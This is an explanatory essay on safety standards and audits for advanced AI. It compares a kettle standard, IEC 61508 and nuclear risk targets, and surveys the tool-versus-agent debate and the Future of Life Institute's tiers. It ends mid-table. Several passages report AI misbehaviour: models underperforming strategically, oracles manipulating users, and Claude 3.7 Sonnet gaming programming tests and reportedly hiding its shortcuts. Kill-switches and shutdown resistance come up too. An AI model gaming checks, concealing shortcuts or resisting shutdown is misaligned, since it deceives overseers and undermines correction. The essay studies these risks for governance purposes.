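# Safety standards for advanced AI: what they would specify and how they could be audited

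## What safety standards and audits are

A safety standard is a written set of requirements for judging whether a product, process or organisation is safe enough. An audit is an independent check of claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the auditor has examined. Both are long established in engineering and commerce, and there are now proposals to apply them to advanced AI. Under these proposals, developers would build AI as a powerful tool, to recognised safety standards, and outside auditors would check that they had done so. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

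"Safe" has a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define safety in *Safety aspects* (2014), their joint guide for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safe product therefore still has hazards, and somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The guide gives no figure for this, but it lists considerations such as cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Under the guide, drafters should review the level when new technology makes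 improvement affordable.

### Kinds of standard

Some standards set a required performance. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give the example of a water pipe in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A performance standard might set the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a way to test samples, and manufacturers could then use any material. A design standard would specify the gauge of copper and the diameter, which would rule out a stainless steel pipe even if it were stronger. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. However, a performance standard is of little use to a buyer if nobody can measure the required performance.

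Other standards set a required process. ISO 9001 covers how an organisation manages quality, so meeting it is only indirect evidence that any one of a firm's products is safe. Others cover test methods. *Types of standards*, a list from the Croatian standards body HZN, describes these as covering matters such as sampling, the use of statistics and the order of tests. An AI developer could face all of these at once. A performance requirement might cap how often a model helps with a cyberattack, a process requirement might name who must approve a release, and a test-method standard might specify how many attempts testers get and which tools they can use.

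A standard's scope matters as much as its type. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however strict it is about the cord.

Most standards are voluntary, and the IEC issues its publications as recommendations. Standards acquire legal weight when a law relies on them, as British law on electrical goods does. *The Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016* (2016) require manufacturers to design and make equipment in line with general safety objectives before putting it on the market. The government separately designates standards, and equipment that complies with one of them is presumed to meet the principal objectives, according to Business Companion, a guidance site for British firms. The law thus sets the aims and leaves most of the detail to engineers. The government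 keeps some control over that detail because it can attach restrictions to a standard it designates. In September 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Designated standards* page, the department dropped a restriction it had proposed on the general standard for household appliances after the responsible committee at BSI, the British standards body, raised concerns.

### Kinds of check, and who makes them

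In AI, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do. Its result might be the share of dangerous requests that the model refused. An audit also checks whether the developer ran the test it reported, whether it tested the same model that it released, and whether the result supports the claim the developer bases on it. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of models, systems or the organisations that run them. They use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training.

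Certification and accreditation are statements made after the checking is done. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines certification as a third party's statement that something fulfils specified requirements, and accreditation as a statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in particular tasks. The body that issued a certificate may repeat its checks at intervals, which the vocabulary calls surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements.

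The same vocabulary classifies checks by who makes them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the product, a second-party check from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a customer, and a third-party check from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A check by a consultant whom a company hires and controls is still first-party. Regulators who enforce product law count as second parties because they represent users' interests.

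An audit is not necessarily independent. ISO/IEC now define it as obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against specified requirements, which a company can do to itself. The older definition that Carnahan and Phelps quote included the word "independent", as do most proposals for auditing AI. Under either definition, the requirements must exist before the audit starts, so an auditor with no standard to apply can investigate a company but cannot judge whether it complies.

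How independent an assessment should be depends on what is at stake. Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's own declaration is generally enough where the consequences of a faulty product are low, where there are suitable penalties for selling one, or where it can be taken off the market. For children's products, by contrast, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent third-party tests, and has penalties and recalls as well. Brundage and colleagues describe a further difficulty with AI. Companies lack credibility when they assess their own systems, but credible independent assessors often lack the necessary inside access that companies have.

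### A kettle, from hazard to certificate

The procedure in ISO/IEC's guide begins by identifying a product's likely users, its intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier does not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour. For an electric kettle, such misuse includes switching it on empty, which overheats the element and may start a fire. Having identified this hazard, the designer estimates the risk and, if it is too high, reduces it until it is tolerable.

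The guide also ranks the ways of reducing risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Features built into a product tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people ignore instructions. A kettle uses all three methods. Its cord may be no longer than 75 cm unless it is coiled, a thermal cut-out interrupts the current when the kettle boils dry, and the instructions may have to warn the user not to remove the lid while water is boiling.

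The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2009), which follows a 2005 IEC text with small changes, shows how a committee turns such hazards into tests. The test for the empty kettle assumes that the main safeguard has already failed, so the laboratory first disables the thermal cut-out. It then stands the kettle on a plywood board about 20 mm thick and runs it dry at 0.85 or 1.15 times its rated power, whichever is worse. Any flames must stay inside the kettle, the board must not ignite, and live parts must be out of reach afterwards. If the kettle passes only because a second, self-resetting cut-out operates, the laboratory tests that cut-out too. It runs the kettle empty, fills it with cool water within two seconds of the cut-out operating, empties it a minute later, and does this 100 times.

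Other hazards get similarly concrete treatment.

| Hazard | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Water reaches the contacts in a cordless kettle's stand | Pour 30 ml of salt water onto the contacts from a height of 200 mm | The insulation withstands 2,500 volts |
| The contacts wear out | Lift the kettle off its stand 10,000 times with current flowing and 10,000 times without | The kettle is fit for further use and still electrically safe |
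| The lid comes off during pouring | Boil a full kettle and pour out about 90% of the water | The lid stays on and water leaves only by the spout |

The laboratory runs all 22 type tests on a sample, preferably one picked at random from regular production. There are only three routine tests, which cover access to live parts, high voltage and earthing. So few are needed because kettles of one model are so alike that examining a few thoroughly gives good evidence about the rest.

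The next step varies by country. In Britain the manufacturer or its authorised representative draws up the declaration of conformity, which must be supported by technical documentation, and applies the mark. In India the maker can seek a licence to use the Bureau's Standard Mark. The IEC does not offer a mark of approval. A maker who wants a certificate goes to an independent certifier, which reviews the test evidence and issues the certificate. An accreditation body may have assessed the certifier. In the United States the Occupational Safety and Health Administration plays a similar role for workplace equipment by recognising and auditing private laboratories.

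The kettle standard is still incomplete. It generally does not cover children playing with the appliance, and countries differ on some tests. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2005) notes that Japan did not apply the plywood test, and that the United States skipped it where the cut-out had already proved reliable. According to the same document, an appliance that complies with the text can still fail the standard's safety principles if examination reveals another feature that makes it dangerous. Committees revise the text as they learn. The current edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), replaced a 2012 edition that had been amended twice. The changes listed in the 2024 edition include limits on surface temperature, strength requirements for handles and rules for remotely operated kettles.

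### Why a frontier model fits badly

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Product law bases a product's safety assessment on its intended purpose, the use for which it is supplied, but a frontier model has no single intended purpose. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. Brundage and colleagues contrast cars and aircraft, which arrived in well-defined domains, with frontier AI, which is spreading through many critical sectors at once. The procedure for the kettle starts from a list of users, uses and foreseeable misuses, and for a general-purpose model that list has no obvious end. Harm can also begin with internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it or without releasing it at all.

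The model also changes after release, as the developer retrains it, gives it new tools and alters the software around it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) note in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that in less than a year ChatGPT moved from one underlying model to another and then gained the ability to process and generate images. The kettle committee, by contrast, took twelve years between editions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

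An engineer can explain from an appliance's design why a cut-out opens at a certain temperature, but the makers of a frontier model cannot explain its behaviour from its design in the same way, because the behaviour comes from training. Manheim and colleagues note that new capabilities can appear as models grow, and that nobody can reliably predict which ones. They add that tampering with the training data may leave no visible trace in the finished model. A test therefore shows what the model did under test, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model will do elsewhere than a test of one kettle is of how the next will behave. That evidence may become weaker still, for a reason appliance laboratories have never had to consider, since Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically.

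Finally, the model can act as an agent, an AI system that carries out many-step tasks through software or equipment. Early in 2023 outside programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several instances of a language model so that they pursued multi-step plans. Manheim and colleagues recount that people had assumed models which only produced text could not do this, and that OpenAI had not anticipated it in its own evaluations of GPT-3.5. An agent's hazards include the steps it chooses itself, as well as what a careless or malicious person does with it. Whether developers should build agents or keep to "tool AI" that stays under human control is disputed.

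Manheim and colleagues conclude that fixed standards cannot keep up with AI, and that auditors must examine the whole development process as well as the finished product. They compare AI with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where inspecting the end result alone cannot establish safety. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audits to cover the whole organisation, and they grade the confidence an audit can support on a scale of AI Assurance Levels. This approach is reasonable for a product that keeps changing. However, although process requirements are easier to write than performance requirements, a company can follow a sound process and still release a dangerous model. A kettle maker can look up both the requirement and the test, but for frontier models, and even more for agents, it is unsettled what a standard would require and how anyone outside the company could tell that the developer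 had met it.

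## Should advanced AI be kept a tool and held to standards?

Standards for AI agents are hard to write, and one response is to build fewer agents. A system that only supplies information, leaving a person to decide whether to act on it, is usually called tool AI. With such a system, an auditor has less behaviour to examine, and the person has a chance to catch a mistake before it does damage. The idea became disputed in 2012, and the term's meaning has since changed in a way that affects what a standard would have to cover.

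### The tool and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping advanced AI a tool in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that hoped to design a safe superhuman AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a reader's repost of part of that critique, uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then reports the result in a form the user can follow, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers can usually separate these two steps, so they can choose to make the second a report. The tool is not instructed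 to maximise anything through that report, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied a month later that tools would be difficult to specify and make safe in similar ways, according to *Tool AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the exchange. Much of the difficulty is in reporting the plan to the user. A useful plan may be too complicated for the user to check, as a proposed DNA sequence for a cancer drug would be, so the programmers must define a good explanation in terms a machine can optimise. If they score explanations by user satisfaction, they will get ones that satisfy the user, whether or not they are accurate. If they use the accuracy of the user's predictions instead, the system could score well with a prediction that comes true only because the user believed it.

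Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a related design, the "oracle", which only answers questions. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Bostrom warned that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions or change the world to make it easier to predict, and that people could misuse even a safe one. Bostrom also worried that a tool running a powerful search for solutions may come up with dangerous plans by itself. One participant in *Superintelligence 16*, part of an online reading group on the book, interpreted this argument to mean that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal. A reply in the same discussion was that ordinary constraint-solving software is transparent and shows no sign of turning into an agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that a tool asked for the most efficient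 plan may well recommend that its owner use it as an agent, because it is the most capable resource the owner has.

These objections apply only when the system is more capable than the person checking it. Even then, they do not show that a tool is as dangerous as an equally capable agent, because whoever has to carry out the tool's plan can still refuse.

Gwern's own argument is that competition favors AI that acts without human review. If human review takes up half the time of each decision in high-speed trading, removing every other delay can at most double the speed, so a rival who removes the human will win. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they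 can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside software to use. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

That last step is about performance, not safety. Gwern also grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. The economic argument is therefore a reason not to rely on each developer to voluntarily build tools rather than agents, and if anything it supports a rule that binds all of them.

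Some of Karnofsky's first readers pointed out a more practical weakness in his version. If the last step can be separated from the rest, anyone can replace the report with an instruction to act, as AutoGPT's programmers in effect did. A standard for tools would have to account for what other people can build around them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its goals and expected a growing collection of AI services instead. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarizes each service as delivering bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Agents would exist as one kind of product, but Drexler said in Effective Altruism's talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that they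 were not central to the picture. The framework suits auditing because an auditor can check limits on task, resources and time. It fits the present industry less well because one general model now sits behind many different services. The limits are therefore in the software around the model, and a customer or an intruder may be able to remove them.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) is the most developed attempt to turn the idea of tool AI into legal requirements. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, treats "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a mnemonic for three characteristics and counts how many a system has to a high degree.

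- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Driverless cars and trading bots qualify, and GPT-4 does not.
- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, and driverless cars do not.
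- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts on the tasks it does best, and, for a general system, does so across a broad range of tasks.

The count gives the first four tiers, and a limit on computing power gives the fifth.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: national authorities audit the system, and testers attack it both from outside and with access to its internals |
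| 2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with its national authority | Quantitative guarantee: authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: authorities certify a mathematical verification that the system meets its specification |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

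Every country where people can use the system must approve its deployment. The Tier 3 specification must include cybersecurity, controllability, robustness to malicious use, and a kill-switch that nobody can remove, and the developer must prove that the system will never resist being turned off.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, explains the thinking behind the guarantees. He writes in the chapter *Engineering the future* that a guarantee should give the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. He accepts that formal proof currently works for quite short programs and simple properties, and calls extending it to AI a very ambitious programme.

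The institute defines tool AI as AI that people can control with a level of assurance that matches its tier. Karnofsky's tool AI did not act, but the institute sets no limit on acting if the developer has demonstrated control, so even an agent can be a tool. This definition avoids the need to separate reporting from acting, a line that AutoGPT had shown to be easy to cross, but it makes the proposal depend entirely on the demonstration. "Build tools" now comes close to meaning "build systems that you can show to be safe", and the standard consists of whatever counts as showing that.

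Aguirre keeps some of the older sense by asking that people stay centrally involved in what a system does and continue to make the important decisions. He also argues that humanity would lose surprisingly little by not building systems strong in all three characteristics, because researchers with good tools could do most of what an artificial researcher would do. He concedes that cures would take longer to arrive and considers this a real drawback. He still favors waiting because people can build such systems later, but may be unable to undo a failure if they hurry.

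### Sorting real systems into the tiers

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is easy to classify. It outperforms any human at one task, but it has no wider scope and takes no actions, so it falls in Tier 1. It would need a national audit but no paperwork before training.

The institute puts OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that answers science questions at doctoral level, in Tier 2 because it is general and intelligent. Whether it also counts as autonomous depends on the software around it. OpenAI used o3 to build Deep research, a feature that searches the web over many steps and then writes a report. The institute defines strong autonomy as many-step work without significant oversight. On that reading, o3 would be in Tier 2 in a chat window and in Tier 3 in Deep research, where the requirement rises from a risk estimate to a mathematical proof.

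A current coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, writes software, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. It is strong in intelligence if it matches expert programmers. Its autonomy depends on whether the user approves every command or lets it run unattended, and a law could hardly assign a tier that changes whenever a customer changes that setting. Its generality depends on whether the assessor considers the product, which is for programming, or the underlying model, which can also draft a contract or plan an experiment. Depending on these choices, the agent could fall anywhere from Tier 1 to Tier 3. The sensible course is to classify the most permissive configuration the developer supplies and the model's full range of abilities, which puts the agent in Tier 3. Its developer would then need a formal proof of controllability before selling it, although programmers already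 use such agents every day.

Some of the institute's own examples are also awkward. It lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. MuZero also plays long games without help, so under a literal reading of "many-step tasks", a games program would be classed as being as dangerous as AGI. The definitions need to refer to what a system's actions can affect.

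Registration and pre-approval also pose a timing problem, because they come before training but the tier depends on capabilities that the developer can measure only afterwards. The institute's text is also unclear about how it treats internal deployment, because the table refers to deployment while the explanation refers to proving safety before release.

The computing limit avoids these judgements because it applies regardless of what the system can do. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might keep it about 40% busy. At that rate, 100,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach the limit of 10²⁷ operations, and 500,000 would need about two months. The largest AI companies can afford clusters of that size, so the limit is no longer remote. Developers seldom publish the total computing used to train a given model,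 so outsiders have to estimate whether it exceeds the limit, and a regulator applying the rule would need access to the training records.

The second limit, 10²⁰ operations a second in use, corresponds to about 250,000 of the same chips. It is harder to interpret because it could apply to one copy of a model working on one problem or to every copy a company runs for its customers. Few systems come near the limit on the first reading, but on the second a chatbot could become illegal if enough people used it.

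### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that AI is a tool and that people should keep control of it. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a new method can cause harm only after someone builds a product with it and others adopt the product. This process has been slow in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. A tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis did well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make institutions cautious. The paper argues that, as a result,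 a system that misreads instructions in dangerous ways would fail in minor roles long before anyone gave it a major one.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may race each other to cut corners, but they regard this as an old problem with known remedies, citing steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Their recent example is driverless cars, where Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They therefore want regulators to focus on how each sector uses AI and to pursue resilience, meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring a licence to build powerful models. They argue that licensing would concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one model would affect everything built on it.

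They also doubt that work on a model alone can make it safe. An attacker who wants to trick an employee may ask a model for a persuasive email, and nothing in the request distinguishes it from marketing. The malicious part of the attack is in the attacker's other software. The best defences are email filters, secure browsers and trained staff.

This point is a bigger problem for the Future of Life Institute's Tier 3 than the difficulty of writing long proofs, which AI can help with, as the institute expects. A proof of "robustness to malicious use" needs a formal definition of malicious use, and if what counts as malicious depends on facts outside the system, no specification of the system can contain that definition. A kill-switch or a limit on network access is better suited to proof because the relevant facts are inside the machine.

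Tier 2 has a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there is neither a record of similar past events, as there is for car accidents, nor a precise model, as there is for poker. A company asked to bound the risk of major harm would also lack both. The institute answers that nuclear power stations meet such a requirement, though its figures for the permitted meltdown risk differ. Its document gives one in a million a year, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, has given one in 10,000. The analogy does not establish whether the nuclear industry's methods would work for AI, which is a question about engineering practice.

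The normal-technology view also has a gap, because most software development has no regulator like those for hospitals and airlines, who can insist on evidence before a new system goes into use. An AI company using its own coding agents internally is even further from any sector's rules. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that regulators could arrive too late if adoption were very fast, though in early 2025 it saw no example of that in consequential work. It also acknowledges that social media went badly, because harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. An agent that writes code for thousands of firms may resemble social media in this respect more than it resembles a car. The driverless car example also supports requiring permits, at least for uses of AI, since the threat of losing a permit helped discipline the companies.

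Even so, the two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that would help whichever camp is right about the future, including transparency requirements for high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. They do not expect compromise on other policies, such as releasing powerful models openly, which would reduce concentration but make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

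### The objection that standards would come too early

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against early standards in a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball opposes early standards even though he takes the technology's potential seriously. In an interview with Robert Wiblin a month later, he said he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years.

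Tegmark proposed an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would require companies to persuade independent experts that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. Ball argued that this would go wrong for several reasons.

The first objection was that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and might ban a system that solved hard problems in mathematics and harmed nobody. Tegmark replied that the law need only name the unacceptable outcomes, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and could leave the rest to the company. This answers the objection for the law Tegmark described, but the institute's own tiers rest on statutory definitions, and the coding agent shows how much depends on those definitions.

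Ball then questioned whether a company could prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask for positive statements about turbine blades and other parts, each with its own standard, rather than proof that an aircraft will never crash. It is unclear what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that regulators care about an overall figure, such as flight hours between failures, and that companies can reach it however they choose. He was recommending a performance standard, which would be difficult to measure for AI. Flight hours between failures can be measured because aircraft fly a great deal and sometimes fail, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts by AI systems to overthrow governments.

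Ball's central point was that, in the American tradition, people first use a technology, courts then deal with the harms, and standards grow out of that experience. Rules written before then, he said, build in assumptions that are hard to remove. He cited the FDA's large clinical trials, which measure average effects across a population and are poorly suited to personalised cancer treatments. The organisations that run the trials now have an interest in keeping them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about laws that label whole fields such as insurance "high-risk", even though the tasks within a field range from deciding claims to scanning documents.

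Tegmark accepted that learning from mistakes had worked for cars and fire, but argued that it stops working for technologies so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, such as hydrogen bombs. Ball had already conceded that the courts cannot deal with a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the company owns. He expected general standards for AI models to emerge over a decade or longer, and when Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, he said "Maybe. Yes."

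Ball therefore needs some other protection against extreme risks in the meantime, and he suggested controls at physical bottlenecks, such as requiring firms that synthesise DNA to screen orders for pathogens. This is a good answer for biological weapons, since someone has to make the organism, but a weaker one for cyberattacks, which can be carried out entirely in software. Ball also doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, had not known what it would do. He greatly overstated the harm, putting it at over 100,000 American babies. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, where the FDA had declined to approve it, and this history supports his case better than the version he told.

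Ball's remaining objection was that interest groups would capture the rules. He argued that a general regulator would attract everyone whose business AI threatens, and that they would use it "as a cudgel" against useful products. He imagined a future model that a panel would unanimously clear of any risk of taking over the world, but that a board of interest groups would block because it might cost jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with one very light requirement, a quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government. But his political strategy gives Ball's worry some support. According to openparliament.ca, Tegmark told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he would begin with child safety because it is winnable, and add national security once the precedent exists. A list of requirements designed to expand can also grow in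 ways he does not intend. AI companies pose a risk as well, because large developers can more easily bear the cost of getting approval in every country.

Nathan Labenz signed an October 2025 statement from the institute calling for superintelligence to be prohibited for now, but he was not convinced by the debate's analogy with medicines. He wrote in his introduction to a repeat of the debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, that he might accept an FDA-like regulator if nothing better were available. He added that the reliance on this comparison supported Ball's point that the statement would be difficult to turn into policy.

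Ball's objections are strongest against rules that fix a method or a threshold before anyone knows whether it is the right one, as the tiers do. They are much weaker against rules that require developers to keep records, report incidents and let outsiders check their tests. Those rules produce the experience needed to choose methods and thresholds, and waiting for that experience is reasonable only if someone is collecting it. Ball said he would be open, depending on the specifics, to guarantees from AI companies about empirical evaluations of their models.

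### Whether any standard could cover superintelligence

A more pessimistic view is that standards are irrelevant for the most capable systems because no developer could meet an adequate one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that engineers grow AI systems through training and cannot make them docile tools just by wanting to. Its evidence includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Users reported that it hid some of these shortcuts in other files. Nobody had asked for this, but the available training methods reward cheating that goes unnoticed. The page also predicts that systems will behave more like agents as developers train them on harder tasks.

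The examples show that training can produce behaviour its designers did not want. They are weaker evidence that control is impossible, since people found the cheating and Anthropic described it in its own documentation. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals. That advantage depends on how well defenders can interpret those internals, and on the system being no better at concealment than they are at detection. With superintelligence, the second condition is by definition in doubt.

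The probabilities each side offers do not help decide the matter. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI is not regulated, and cited a calculation in which a popular method of supervising superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in its most optimistic scenario. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover at about 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot.

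If the pessimists are right, a standard that requires proof of control amounts to a ban, and the honest course is to legislate for one. The October 2025 statement calls for such a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Ball's best reply is that researchers cannot find out whether an advanced AI system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would leave the work to a sanctioned monopoly, which he considers dangerous in itself. That is a serious objection to a ban, but it does not show that such a system would be safe to release.

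A ban on superintelligence would still require many of the same measurements as a standard. Someone would have to establish how much computing power a company had used, what the resulting system could do and whether the company was already running it internally. The ban would also not settle what companies should have to show about the coding agents they sell today, which are neither narrow tools like AlphaFold nor superintelligences.

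## How other industries set a safety level and show it is met

Operators of chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations have to show that a disaster is unlikely enough, usually without ever having had one. Their engineers decide how often each kind of accident would be tolerable, then add protective systems reliable enough to keep it below that frequency. Software complicated this work long before machine learning did, and it met the same objections that people now raise to AI. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian course text for engineering students, recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists questioned whether anyone should use them for safety. Relays were easy to understand and check, whereas a software fault could stay hidden for a long time, and any update might introduce another.

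### From a hazard to an integrity level

The eventual answer was IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. A safety function detects a dangerous situation and returns the equipment to a safe state, as the thermal cut-out does in a kettle. The standard first appeared in 1998, and IEC (2010) is its second edition. Voting on a third closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

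IEC 61508 divides a system's life into 16 phases, from the first concept to decommissioning. Analysts first describe the "equipment under control", such as a storage tank or a train, without its safety systems, because they do not yet know which ones it needs. They then ask what could go wrong, how often it would happen and what the consequences would be, usually in a workshop with people who design, operate and maintain such equipment. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the hazards are the rotating drum and the water, and the hazardous event is the door opening during a wash. The consequences could range from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

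The analysts next compare each risk with the tolerable level, which IEC 61508 leaves to authorities, companies or society to set. Suppose a tank would overflow once every two years with only its ordinary controls, and the owner will tolerate one overflow in 400 years. The owner needs an automatic shut-off that makes overflows 200 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. This failure probability, 0.005, falls in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs).

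| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions that act less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act more often or continuously | The hourly rate as years of running per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 110 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 110 to 1,100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 to 11,000 |
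| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,000 to 110,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one function, such as closing a valve when the tank is full, not to a whole system. An AI model could not be "SIL 3" in general, because the rating would have no meaning until somebody named the dangerous event and the response. Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4, the highest level, as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions comply with it.

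The failure rates cover only part of the problem. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, but they have no such record for a mistake in a new program. Each level therefore also has requirements for hardware fault tolerance, for how programmers write and check software, and for the competence of the people involved. These requirements become stricter as the level rises. For software, a SIL largely reflects how carefully people built it. *Safety aspects*, the ISO/IEC guide behind the kettle standard, also starts from tolerable risk, but a laboratory can test a kettle's safety directly. Testing complex software this way is much harder, and IEC 61508 is not wholly consistent about whether it can be done. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software,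 while another states that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

Verification continues throughout the system's life. Designers must write a safety requirements specification and keep it up to date, and reviewers check the work against it at each stage. Before start-up, engineers test the complete set of protections at the plant. While the plant operates, which can be for 30 years or more, its owner records failures, recalculates the failure probability from them, and replaces parts or tests more often if the result no longer meets the SIL. The owner must also put other protection in place while a safety function is out of service.

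After any modification, the work must return to whichever earlier phase the change affects. A new valve of the same type might need only a fresh test, while storing a more flammable liquid would require revisiting the hazard analysis. An AI developer could adopt this rule unchanged, but following it would take a lot of work. Retraining alters the component on which every other result depends, so the developer would have to go back at least to verification. If the new model could do things the old one could not, the developer would also have to repeat the hazard analysis.

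### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's proposed risk tiers would require such a limit for AI. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) documents give different figures for different events, and they do not support the proposal's claim that US plants must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million.

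| Event | Figure, per reactor per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the reactor core, including a meltdown | 1 in 10,000 | Subsidiary objective |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 | Subsidiary objective |
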